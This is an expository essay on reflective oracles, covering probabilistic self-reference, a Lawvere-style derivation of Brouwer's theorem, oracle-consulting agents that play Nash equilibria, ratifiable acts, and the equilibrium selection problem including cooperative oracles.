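Christiano had already applied a fixed-point theorem to a problem of self-reference in 2013, in work with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The problem came from a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that hosted the work, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in its *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*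 (2013).

The four authors replaced truth with probability. Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself. A reader's correction to the *walkthrough of definability of truth* gives the principle that P must satisfy for all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 1/2." If P(G) were below 1/2, the system would be certain of that, and hence certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) = 1/2.

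The system can narrow P(G) to an arbitrarily small interval around 1/2, but it cannot determine with certainty whether P(G) is exactly 1/2 or slightly less. Binary search on a reflective oracle has the same limitation.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, his account of the work, Yudkowsky credits Christiano with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem and concedes that the proof does not show how to compute the probabilities.

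Reflective oracles developed from Benya Fallenstein's 2014 truth predicate, and the existence proofs for both use the infinite-dimensional Kakutani theorem in almost the same way. The predicate applies only to sentences that stay true under any sufficiently small change in its values. The closed-graph argument needs this property, and the comparison eval(M) > p has it automatically, because a number above p stays above p after a small enough change.

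### Turning the diagonal argument around

The existence proof relies on Brouwer's theorem or something stronger. A later result derives Brouwer's theorem from reflective oracles, using a theorem that F. William Lawvere published in 1969. *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) describes Lawvere's theorem as in some sense the essence of all diagonal arguments, including the one for the halting problem.

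In simplified form, the argument starts with a list f of functions from a set A to a set X, where f(a) is the function with label a. If every function from A to X is on the list, then every map h from X to X has a fixed point. To see why, define g(a) = h(f(a)(a)). Since g is on the list, it has some label i, and g(i) = f(i)(i). By the definition of g, g(i) = h(f(i)(i)), which is h(g(i)). So g(i) is a fixed point of h.

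Logicians usually use this to prove that a complete list cannot exist. The map that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so no list can contain every function from A to {0, 1}. The liar machine uses the same swap. If X is instead the interval from 0 to 1 and all the maps are continuous, every h has a fixed point and the obstacle disappears. This raises the converse question of whether a complete list then exists.

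In 2017 a contributor to the forum proved that a reflective oracle provides such a list. Each function f on the list assigns a number f(n) between 0 and 1 to every whole number n. The list consists of the functions for which some oracle machine always halts on input n and outputs 1 with probability f(n).

The obvious list, with one entry for each program, has gaps because some programs run forever. Ordinary computation cannot fill them. A reflective oracle lets us replace each program with a machine that imitates it through binary search and always halts. The new list therefore includes every computable function, and an oracle machine can compute the list.

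Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's argument. Given a continuous map h from a cube of any finite dimension to itself, we can store enough information about h in an ordinary oracle for a machine to compute it. We then construct a reflective oracle for machines that can also consult this stored information. The function g from Lawvere's proof is now computable, so it is on the list, and we can obtain a fixed point of h from its label.

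The post's author calls this proof circular, because the existence of reflective oracles depends on Kakutani's theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's. The proof therefore gives no independent reason to believe Brouwer's theorem. It does suggest that Fallenstein and colleagues had little choice of method, because any proof that reflective oracles exist, and still exist when machines can access extra stored information, would also prove Brouwer's theorem.

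McCallum looked for a derivation of Brouwer's theorem that does not use oracles. The direct route would require a topological space A with a continuous map onto the space of all continuous functions from A to [0, 1], and McCallum argues that standard set theory rules out such a space. The paper instead derives Brouwer's theorem from a generalized form of Lawvere's theorem, but this derivation cannot be correct as written. McCallum states that it makes no essential use of the assumption that the space can shrink continuously to a point. The remaining conditions also allow a circle, and a quarter turn of a circle is a continuous map with no fixed point.

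## How do agents that consult the oracle come to play a Nash equilibrium?

Each agent asks the oracle whether action 1 would be better for it than action 0, and acts on the answer. A reflective oracle must answer all the agents' questions correctly at once. Since each answer determines an action that affects the other agents, the actions must be best replies to one another, which makes them a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this by designing one agent that chooses well in a world that contains it, then putting several such agents in the same world.

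### An agent inside a program

The world is a program W, which simulates the environment and returns a description of what happened. Along the way it runs the agent's own program, A, to find out what the agent does. Fallenstein and colleagues give a very small example:

W() = $20 if A() = 0, and $15 otherwise

Both W and A are probabilistic oracle machines that consult the same oracle. If the agent is unsure which world it lives in, W picks a candidate world at random, using the agent's probabilities, and then runs it. A single program can therefore represent all of the agent's uncertainty about the laws of physics and the initial state of the world.

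To choose between actions, the agent also has to consider what would happen if it took the other action. It does this with a counterfactual world program, W_A(a), which is the same world with the agent's output replaced by a. In the example, W_A(0) returns $20 and W_A(1) returns $15. For a robot in a simulated physics, W_A(a) would run the simulation as usual but overwrite the signal that leaves the robot's decision component. Since the agent actually takes the action A(), W() has to equal W_A(A()).

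The agent follows causal decision theory. Like other decision theories, it assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks actions by expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. The probabilities depend on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the theory takes this dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential. The agent therefore considers what its action would bring about and ignores anything the action merely indicates. W_A does this by changing a and holding fixed whatever a does not influence.

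The designer has to supply W_A, because W does not determine it. If A always plays 0, the requirement that W() equal W_A(A()) does not constrain W_A(1), which could return $15 or nothing. The oracle answers questions about the causal model it receives and does not check whether the model is right.

### The question the agent asks

The agent's utility function u is a table that gives every outcome a rational score from 0 to 1, and U(a) is the expected score of W_A(a). The agent should play 1 if U(1) is larger than U(0) and 0 if it is smaller. If they are equal, it may play either or randomize.

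The agent can't estimate U(0) and U(1) by running W_A many times and averaging, because other agents in the world may be doing the same, which would bring back the infinite regress. So it asks the oracle. But the oracle compares one machine's probability with a threshold, while the agent wants to compare two expected utilities. Fallenstein and colleagues convert one comparison into the other with a machine E:

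1. E runs W_A(1) and looks up the score of the outcome, u₁.
2. E runs W_A(0) separately and looks up its score, u₀.
3. E outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and otherwise 0.

The difference u₁ − u₀ lies between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and halving turns it into a probability, and a difference of zero becomes 1/2. The agent's whole program is then

A() = O(E, 1/2)

A passes E's text to the oracle without ever running E. In the example, suppose $20 scores 1 and $15 scores 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375. This is below 1/2, so a reflective oracle returns 0 and A takes the $20.

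Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that A maximizes expected utility if and only if O is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). The proof is short. The expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, so

P(E = 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2

This is above 1/2 exactly when U(1) > U(0), and below 1/2 exactly when U(1) < U(0). To be reflective on this query, the oracle must return 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and may do anything when U(1) = U(0). Since A plays whatever the oracle returns, A maximizes expected utility exactly when the oracle is reflective on this query.

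An agent with more than two actions compares action 0 with action 1, then the better of the two with action 2, and so on.

### Several agents in one world

Now let the world contain n agents:

W() = F(A₁(), …, Aₙ())

F represents the rest of the world. It takes the agents' actions and produces an outcome. Agent i's counterfactual program Wᵢ(a) is F with agent i's action set to a and the other agents run as usual. Each agent has its own utility function uᵢ and its own comparison machine Eᵢ, and plays Aᵢ() = O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

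With two agents, E₁ contains the program A₂, which refers to E₂, which contains A₁, which refers back to E₁. Kleene's recursion theorem lets programs refer to one another in such a circle. When E₁ runs A₂, A₂ passes the text of E₂ to the oracle in a single call and then stops. It does not run E₂, so this avoids the regress that kept the two simulating programs from halting.

The agents are now in a game where each chooses 0 or 1, and player i's payoff for a list of actions is the expected value of uᵢ for the outcome F produces from those actions. Let sᵢ be the probability that Aᵢ outputs 1. Theorem 4.1 states that the probabilities s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if O is reflective on all n queries (Eᵢ, 1/2).

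To prove it, Fallenstein and colleagues restate the definition of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player gives positive probability only to actions that maximize its expected payoff against the others' strategies. Inside Wᵢ, the other agents make fresh, independent oracle calls, so they play 1 with the same probabilities sⱼ as in the actual world. So player i meets the equilibrium condition exactly when Aᵢ maximizes expected utility in Wᵢ. By Theorem 3.1, this holds exactly when O is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2).

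If F returns the list of actions, any game with two actions per player and rational payoffs fits this form once the payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because a reflective oracle exists, every such game has a Nash equilibrium. This is a special case of the theorem John Nash proved in 1951.

Every equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle. We can construct this oracle by setting its answers to the n queries to the equilibrium probabilities and using the general existence theorem to make it reflective on all other queries. The answers we set are then reflective as well, by Theorem 4.1. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play.

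Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to extensive-form games, in which players move repeatedly and may see some of each other's moves. Their equilibrium can be read as similarly circular, because every player assumes that the others are playing best responses to the strategies that this assumption produces.

### A game with numbers

In the game below, player 1 wants to match player 2's action, and player 2 wants to mismatch. Player 1 cares more about matching on action 1. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

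| | Player 2 plays 0 | Player 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 0 | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 plays 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If player 1 plays 1, it expects s₂. If it plays 0, it expects (1 − s₂)/2. Player 2 expects 1 − s₁ from playing 1 and s₁ from playing 0. Putting these into the formula for the comparison machines gives

P(E₁ = 1) = (1 + 3s₂)/4

P(E₂ = 1) = 1 − s₁

Suppose the oracle made player 1 play 1 more than half the time. E₂ would then output 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle would have to return 0 to player 2 every time. That would make s₂ equal 0, and E₁ would output 1 with probability 1/4. The oracle would then have to return 0 to player 1 every time too, which contradicts the supposition.

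Suppose instead that player 1 played 1 less than half the time. Player 2 would always play 1, E₁ would always output 1, and player 1 would have to play 1 every time, which is again a contradiction. So s₁ is exactly 1/2.

The oracle therefore answers player 1's question at random, which it may do only if P(E₁ = 1) is exactly 1/2. That requires (1 + 3s₂)/4 = 1/2, so s₂ = 1/3. Every reflective oracle makes player 1 play action 1 with probability 1/2 and player 2 play action 1 with probability 1/3. Player 1's expected payoff is then 1/3 from either action, and player 2's is 1/2.

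Each player's odds depend on the other player's payoffs. Player 1 plays 1 half the time because that makes player 2 indifferent between the two actions, and player 2 plays 1 with probability 1/3 because that makes player 1 indifferent. If we lower player 1's payoff for matching on 0 from 1/2 to 1/4, player 1 still plays 1 half the time, but player 2's probability of playing 1 falls from 1/3 to 1/5, even though player 2's payoffs stay the same.

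A familiar oddity of mixed equilibria is that an indifferent player has no reason to prefer the equilibrium probabilities to any others. Gibbard (1992) wrote of such cases, "Only one strategy recommends itself, but it recommends other strategies equally."

A₁ doesn't have to work out the right odds, because it plays whatever answer the oracle gives. The oracle's odds have to be 1/2 for its answers to be consistent. A₁ can't tell that it is indifferent, since no finite number of queries can confirm that a probability is exactly 1/2. If a designer replaced A₁ with a program that always plays 1, player 2 would always play 0, and the new player 1 would earn nothing, whereas playing 0 would have earned it 1/2.

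### Turning queries into players

Fallenstein and colleagues also go in the other direction and build a game from a set of queries so that every Nash equilibrium of the game yields an oracle that is reflective on the set. The set must be finite, closed (its machines make only queries that are in the set) and bounded (no machine makes more than some number B of oracle calls). By Theorem 5.1, a set of n queries gives a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions.

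Each query (Mᵢ, pᵢ) has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 represents the oracle's probability xᵢ of returning 1. This player should prefer 1 when Mᵢ outputs 1 with probability above pᵢ, and 0 when the probability is below pᵢ. So action 0 gives a fixed utility of pᵢ, and action 1 must give an expected utility of P(Mᵢ = 1).

Since Mᵢ makes at most B calls, one can list every way the answers might come out and write P(Mᵢ = 1) as a polynomial in the x's. A term like x² stands for two independent answers to the same query, which one main player cannot provide because each player moves only once in this game. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore give every main player B copies, and give each copy an auxiliary player that forces the copy to use the main player's odds. The game then has n main players, nB copies and nB auxiliaries.

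The copy earns 1 if its action matches the auxiliary's. The auxiliary earns 1 if its action matches the main player's but not the copy's. Let q be the main player's probability of playing 1 and c the copy's. The auxiliary expects c(1 − q) from playing 0 and q(1 − c) from playing 1, and the first minus the second is c − q.

- If c is above q, the auxiliary always plays 0. The copy then does best by always playing 0 too, so c is 0 and cannot be above q.
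- If c is below q, the auxiliary always plays 1. The copy then always plays 1, so c is 1 and cannot be below q.

Hence c equals q in every equilibrium. (The paper's proof treats q = 0, q = 1 and the values in between separately, but this one comparison covers them all.)

The machine M from earlier calls O(M, 1/2) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. For this machine, n is 1 and B is 2, so the game has five players. The main player gets 1/2 if it plays 0. If it plays 1, it gets 1 when both copies play 0 and 0 otherwise, and this payoff has the same expected value as the polynomial. In equilibrium, (1 − x)² must equal 1/2, which is the same condition that the definition of a reflective oracle imposes on M.

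Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will therefore find the oracle's answers to such a set of queries. The conversion is inefficient, however. For example, the two queries in the worked game above form such a set, but converting them back into a game gives ten players instead of two, because E₁ and E₂ each run the other agent twice.

### Are players still special?

Fallenstein and colleagues present Theorem 4.1 as a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world. Agent 1 works with W₁, in which A₂ is a subroutine like any other. The formula F(A₁(), …, Aₙ()) lists the players, as the classical theory does, but only so that the theorem can refer to them.

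Suppose we replace player 2 in the worked game with a coin that produces a 1 with probability 0.4. We build agent 1 from its world program by the same recipe as before, and we don't have to tell it whether it faces a coin or an opponent. E₁ now outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4, or 0.55, so agent 1 always plays 1, which is the best reply to the coin.

As early as 1996, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that other agents' acts are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). In the models that entry describes, a theorist specifies what each player believes about the others. Agents with a reflective oracle instead get these beliefs from the world program and the oracle.

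The agent and the oracle still get special treatment. To write W_A, someone has to specify which signal in the world counts as the agent's output, because the laws of physics don't. Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that a machine with access to the same oracle as the agents can compute those laws. Players are then made of the same material as rocks and clouds, but that material includes a device that no ordinary program can reproduce.

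So the claim holds for opponents, and it depends on a large assumption about the world. This still seems like progress over the classical account, because a single oracle works for every game and nobody has to identify the players beforehand. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest that studying perfect reasoners embedded in their environment could help researchers tell which features of real agents come from limited computing power and which come from being part of the world they reason about.

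### One oracle, independent answers

The agents in Theorem 4.1 all consult the same oracle. Each Wᵢ contains the full source code of every other agent and the true rules of the environment, and all the Wᵢ come from the same F. If two agents had different beliefs about F, each would still maximize expected utility according to its own beliefs, but they would be playing different games and their actions need not be in equilibrium.

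The agents also reason causally by construction. When agent i compares its two actions, it holds the other agents' behavior fixed, even if one of them runs an exact copy of agent i's program. An agent that treated its own action as evidence about the copy's action could choose differently.

The agents reach a Nash equilibrium in particular because their oracle calls are independent. According to *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, a characteristic assumption of Nash equilibria is that the players' choices do not cause one another, so the probabilities of their choices are independent. Other solution concepts do not require this independence. In a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, each player receives a private signal before acting, and the signals may be related. No player can gain by departing from its strategy,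 given what its signal reveals about the others.

The *MIRIx Stanford report* (2015) describes a May 2015 workshop where Jessica Taylor and five others replaced the oracle with a random choice among deterministic oracles, so that its answers to different queries could be correlated. They left the agents unchanged. The result was what the report calls a "joint Nash equilibrium", a weaker notion than the correlated equilibrium one might expect. Each agent takes account of correlations among the other players' actions but ignores any correlation between those actions and its own.

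Suppose that in Matching Pennies a single coin toss determines the oracle's answers to both players, so that both play heads or both play tails. B, who wants to mismatch, loses every time. The oracle's answers still count as reflective, because B's comparison machine evaluates heads and tails against an A that plays each half the time, and both moves score equally. This could not happen in a correlated equilibrium, because B's signal would reveal A's move and B would do the opposite.

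A later forum post, *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, fixes this by having each agent ask what the others do given the answer that it receives itself. If B receives "tails", then A is playing tails too, so tails is the wrong answer for B and the arrangement fails the test. Under this change, the reflective distributions over oracles correspond exactly to the correlated equilibria of the game. The post rules out liar machines by forbidding queries that depend on the distribution of their own answers.

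### Where the correct beliefs come from

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) work out what players must know for a Nash equilibrium to follow. They start by observing that if every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to the rest. If players randomize, they need to know each other's probabilities but not the resulting choices.

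Aumann and Brandenburger's main results concern players who do not randomize. A mixed strategy instead represents the other players' uncertainty about what someone will do, called a conjecture. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. With three or more, two players might disagree about what a third will do, so Aumann and Brandenburger also require a common prior, meaning that players' beliefs differ only because their information differs. The conjectures must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

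Agents with a reflective oracle fit the simple observation most closely. Agent 1 correctly predicts the probabilities of agent 2's actions and responds to them, without considering whether agent 2 is rational. The shared F and the shared oracle take the place of the common prior. Agents 1 and 2 can't disagree about agent 3, because their comparison machines run the same program for agent 3 with the same oracle.

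Many game theorists object to conditions of this kind because they don't explain how players would come to have correct beliefs about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such beliefs seem to conflict with the idea of choosing simultaneously, without knowing the others' choices. A reflective oracle does not answer this objection, because it provides correct beliefs by definition and leaves open whether agents could learn them. But the existence proof shows that players who are themselves programs can all hold correct beliefs about each other at the same time if they have access to a reflective oracle. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions leave open whether such players could do so.

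The oracle also brings together two interpretations of mixed strategies that game theorists usually treat as rivals. In one, players actually randomize, and in the other, the probabilities are only other players' beliefs. Under the second interpretation, the players' beliefs can be in equilibrium when their actions are not. In the worked game, suppose player 2 believes that player 1 is equally likely to play 0 or 1, and player 1 believes that player 2 plays 1 with probability 1/3. Both are indifferent, so player 1 could always play 1 and player 2 could always play 0 without either being irrational, even though player 1 would do better by switching to 0. With a reflective oracle this can't happen, because each agent acts with the same probabilities that the other assigns to it.

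### Acts that survive being chosen

Fallenstein and colleagues compare their reflective conditions to self-ratification, a requirement that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. An act is self-ratifying if it still has the highest causal expected utility after the agent takes into account that it is performing that act. In Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, flipping a fair coin meets this requirement, but choosing heads or tails does not, because playing either is evidence that the opponent foresaw it and played the other.

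The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea of ratifiable acts, and Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proved that they exist under certain conditions. Like the existence proof for reflective oracles, the proof uses Kakutani's theorem. It assumes that randomizing does not itself lower the agent's utility. It also assumes that the choice to randomize provides no evidence of its own, so that what an agent learns from choosing a mixture of acts is the corresponding mixture of what it would learn from choosing each act.

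Halpern's example has a red box and a blue box. A very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box it expects the agent not to choose. The only ratifiable act is to choose each box with probability 1/2. For an agent A with a reflective oracle, this can be written as a world program in which the predictor runs A once and puts the money in the box that run didn't choose. If A takes the red box with probability s, the money is in the red box with probability 1 − s and in the blue box with probability s, so the oracle must make s equal to 1/2.

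Halpern then changes the rules so that the predictor puts the money in the red box if it expects the agent to randomize. Under these rules, no decision is ratifiable. An agent that randomizes at all would do better by taking the red box for certain, but if it does that, the money is in the blue box.

An agent A with a reflective oracle still has an optimal choice in this case, because no predictor that is itself an oracle machine can follow Halpern's rule perfectly. Suppose action 1 is taking the red box. The predictor can query the oracle on (A, 0) and (A, 1), and conclude that A randomizes if the answers are 1 and 0, respectively. If A always takes the red box, its probability of taking action 1 equals the threshold in the second query, so the oracle may answer either way, and can return 0 at least half the time. The predictor then wrongly classifies A as randomizing at least half the time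 and puts the money in the red box, which makes red at least as good a choice as blue.

Other cases do not fit the oracle's framework at all. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, considers one from the philosopher Andy Egan. You can shoot a king whose death would bring a golden age, worth 10, but if you miss he will have you tortured, worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. A brain lesion, which 30 percent of people have, makes people miss and also makes them more willing to shoot. Of those with the lesion, 70 percent shoot, compared with 10 percent of those without it.

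Someone who decides to shoot should therefore think it 75 percent likely that they have the lesion, which makes shooting worth −5. If they decide not to shoot, they should put the probability at only 12.5 percent, which makes shooting worth 7.5. Neither choice is ratifiable, and tossing a coin does not help here. If the coin is unrelated to the lesion, tossing it leaves the probability of the lesion at 30 percent. Shooting is then worth 4, so shooting outright is better than leaving the decision to the coin.

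No world program of the kind in Theorem 3.1 can reproduce this case. A's action comes from a single oracle call, independent of everything else in the world, so a lesion cannot make A more likely to shoot. If we write the program anyway, with a lesion that only affects the aim, the agent calls the oracle, finds that shooting is worth 4, and shoots.

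## When several answers are self-consistent, which one does the oracle give?

The definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which of several self-consistent answers the oracle gives. The liar machine has only one consistent answer probability, but a small change to its program produces a machine with three.

### The self-fulfilling machine

M = O(M, 1/2)

This machine, M, queries the oracle on whether M will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the oracle's answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so P(M = 1) is also x. If x is above 1/2, the oracle must always return 1, so x is 1. If x is below 1/2, the oracle must always return 0, so x is 0. If x is exactly 1/2, the oracle may randomize, so 1/2 is also consistent.

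*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* points out that there are reflective oracles for each of these three values and for no others. M's program is the same in all three cases, so predicting M requires knowing which oracle it consults as well as its program.

Averaging reflective oracles doesn't help. If one returns 1 half the time and another always returns 1, their average returns 1 with probability 3/4, which is not consistent.

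We also can't always choose an oracle that varies smoothly with the program. Suppose a machine outputs the oracle's answer about itself with probability 0.4, and otherwise flips a coin that gives 1 with probability t. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6t + 0.4x. When t is 0, this is at most 0.4, so x must be 0. When t is 1, it is at least 0.6, so x must be 1. For t strictly between 1/6 and 5/6, the consistent values of x are 0, 1 and a third value that falls as t rises. Any rule that picks one x for each t therefore has to jump somewhere. This means a tiny change in one agent's program can completely change the oracle's answers, which makes it hard to work out what an agent would gain by running a different program.

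### One game, three oracles

The same thing happens in games. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both play 1, 1/2 if both play 0, and 0 if their choices differ. They use the agent program from the previous section, which asks the oracle whether action 1 is better and plays the answer. If player 2 plays 1 with probability s₂, player 1's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3s₂)/4. This is above 1/2 when s₂ > 1/3 and below 1/2 when s₂ < 1/3. The same holds with the players swapped.

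The game therefore has three equilibria. Both players always play 1 and each get 1, both always play 0 and each get 1/2, or each plays 1 with probability 1/3. In the mixed equilibrium, they mismatch with probability 4/9, and each player's expected payoff is only 1/3.

Each of these equilibria comes from some reflective oracle, by the construction in the previous section. That construction uses part (ii) of Theorem 2.1 in Fallenstein and colleagues' paper, which lets us fix the oracle's answers to some queries and make it reflective on all the others.

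To get the mixed equilibrium, we make the oracle return 1 with probability 1/3 on the two players' queries. These answers are reflective too, because the strategies they produce form an equilibrium.

If we had set both probabilities to 1/2, the theorem would still give an oracle with those answers, but it would not be reflective. Each comparison machine would output 1 with probability 0.625, so a reflective oracle would have to return 1 every time, and this one would return 1 only half the time.

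This argument assumes that the payoffs do not depend on the oracle. If the rest of the world also consulted it, filling in the remaining answers could change the game whose equilibrium we had chosen.

In game theory, the equilibrium selection problem is the question of which equilibrium players will reach. Agents with a reflective oracle don't face this problem themselves because the oracle, in Wyeth and colleagues' words, "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for their beliefs about each other. The problem moves to the choice of oracle. If the oracle's fixed point is the equilibrium where both agents play 0, each agent correctly learns that the other will play 0, concludes that playing 1 would earn nothing, and earns half of what both could have earned.

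Differences between reflective oracles extend well beyond games. Because an oracle can complete non-halting machines in many ways, any probability distribution over sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that if an ordinary program can approximate a distribution to any requested precision, that distribution is computable with every reflective oracle. They leave open whether any others are.

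### Players who consult different oracles

Suppose player 1 consults an oracle from the equilibrium where both play 1, and player 2 consults one from the equilibrium where both play 0. Player 1 plays 1 and expects a payoff of 1. Player 2 plays 0 and expects a payoff of 1/2. Their actions don't match, so both get 0.

Each oracle is reflective only about machines that consult it. Player 1's oracle correctly predicts what player 2's program would do if that program were connected to player 1's oracle, but the program is connected to a different oracle. The table gives the expected payoff, which is the same for both players, for each pairing of oracles.

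| | Player 2's oracle: both play 1 | Player 2's oracle: both play 0 | Player 2's oracle: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's oracle: both play 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Player 1's oracle: both play 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Player 1's oracle: mixed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If a game has only one equilibrium, the players don't need to share an oracle. In the previous section's worked game, for example, two players with different oracles would still play the equilibrium. Even in the coordination game, the two oracles only have to agree on the queries the game involves.

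Giving each player a separate oracle does not avoid sharing if each oracle must answer questions about machines that use the other. Oracles that answered such questions consistently would together form one fixed point, which amounts to a single shared oracle. Wyeth and colleagues note the need for consistency, but they consider separate oracles as a way to handle players with different sets of actions, not to avoid sharing.

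Wyeth and colleagues consider whether the theory could apply to humans. They call the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle "critical" and find it hard to justify. People have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how it stops, but there is no obvious reason for two people's reasoning to stop at the same fixed point.

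They find the assumption more sensible for an agent that predicts itself. Such an agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment, and nobody else has to agree with it. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or subagents within one cognitive architecture, might share an oracle. The suggestion about culture seems plausible for games like this one, since cultures have conventions such as which side of the road to drive on.

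*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that agents with different priors can share a single reflective oracle, because the oracle is not itself the predictor. Each agent builds its own predictor by weighting hypotheses according to its prior. Two agents can therefore disagree about which world they live in, as long as they use the same answers about what each program would do.

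### Ruling out oracles with noise

In the coordination game, the oracle that makes both players play 1 is best for both. Several researchers have looked for a general principle that would pick out such oracles.

The *MIRIx Stanford report* on a 2015 workshop borrows a test from game theory called trembling-hand perfection. The test keeps only equilibria that are limits of equilibria in slightly noisy versions of the game, where each player has a small chance of taking any action by accident. To apply it to oracles, the report adds noise to the oracle calls and lets the noise shrink to zero.

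This test does rule out some bad equilibria. If we lower the payoff for both playing 0 from 1/2 to 0, both playing 0 is still an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing alone. But with any noise, the other player sometimes plays 1, so playing 1 is strictly better.

In the original game, all three equilibria pass. If the other player intends to play 0 but plays 1 by accident one time in a hundred, playing 0 earns 0.495 and playing 1 earns 0.01, so both players stay with 0. The mixed equilibrium also passes, since it already gives both actions positive probability.

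### Cooperative oracles

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed a more ambitious principle, developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each machine has a utility function, perhaps written as a comment in its source code. We then choose a reflective oracle that is roughly Pareto optimal, meaning no other choice would make one machine better off without making another worse off. In the coordination game, this selects the oracle that makes both players play 1.

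The principle only chooses between fixed points. Programs still have to follow their code, and the oracle's answers still have to be correct. The principle therefore can't help the agents from the previous section in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose players 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities p and q, and their payoffs are 2q − p and 2p − q. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so agents who play best replies never cooperate. Both get 0, and there is no other equilibrium to select.

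To do better, the agents need different programs. *Reflective oracles and superationality* had already examined whether agents with reflective oracles could improve on Nash equilibria. In Garrabrant's example, each player cooperates with the same probability as the other, using binary search to imitate it. If p and q are the players' probabilities of cooperating, every outcome with p = q is consistent, from 0 to 1. Each player's payoff is then p, so a cooperative oracle selects p = q = 1.

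A second post in the series, *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, generalizes this example. Each player specifies a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, the player must have at least one acceptable response, and these responses must meet the convexity and closed-graph conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem then guarantees that some outcome is in every player's fair set.

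We can find a Pareto optimum among these outcomes by keeping only those that are best for player 1, then only those of the remaining outcomes that are best for player 2, and so on.

The players don't need to have the same idea of fairness. Suppose each thinks that it should cooperate 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. If it gets less than 1.1, it lowers the most it will let the other get by 0.1 for every unit of the shortfall. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome only if U₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − U₁), where U₁ and U₂ are the two players' utilities, and player 2 has the same condition with the players swapped. Among the outcomes that meet both conditions, the only Pareto optimum gives each player 23/30, or about 0.77. Each gets about 0.23 less than under full cooperation because their demands are incompatible, but bargaining doesn't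 break down.

In other cases, the principle does not determine the outcome. Suppose player 2 always cooperates and considers that fair, while player 1 accepts any outcome with p ≤ q. Every p from 0 to 1 is then acceptable and gives a Pareto optimal outcome, because any change that helps one player hurts the other. At one extreme, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets −1; at the other, each gets 1. The post's rule is then to choose arbitrarily.

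Suppose we change the coordination game so that player 1 prefers the equilibrium where both play 1, and player 2 prefers the one where both play 0. Both equilibria are now Pareto optimal, so the players could still choose different actions if they consult separate cooperative oracles.

### Bystanders and endless chains

An oracle has to answer questions about all programs, so for every machine with a utility function, there is another with the opposite one. Any change to the oracle that helps one machine therefore hurts another. This makes every reflective oracle Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality can't be used to choose between them.

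Garrabrant's solution is to ignore bystanders. One machine depends on another if it queries the oracle about the other's output, directly or through a chain of other machines. In *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, a change counts as an improvement for a player if it meets three conditions:

- The player itself gains.
- Nobody that the player depends on loses.
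- Everyone who does not depend on the player acts as before.

A third party's preference that the two prisoners defect cannot block their cooperation, because the third party depends on the prisoners and not the other way around.

With finitely many players, there is always an outcome that no such change can improve. To find one, we start with a group whose members depend only on one another and choose a Pareto optimum for them. We then treat their actions as fixed and move on to the players who depend on them.

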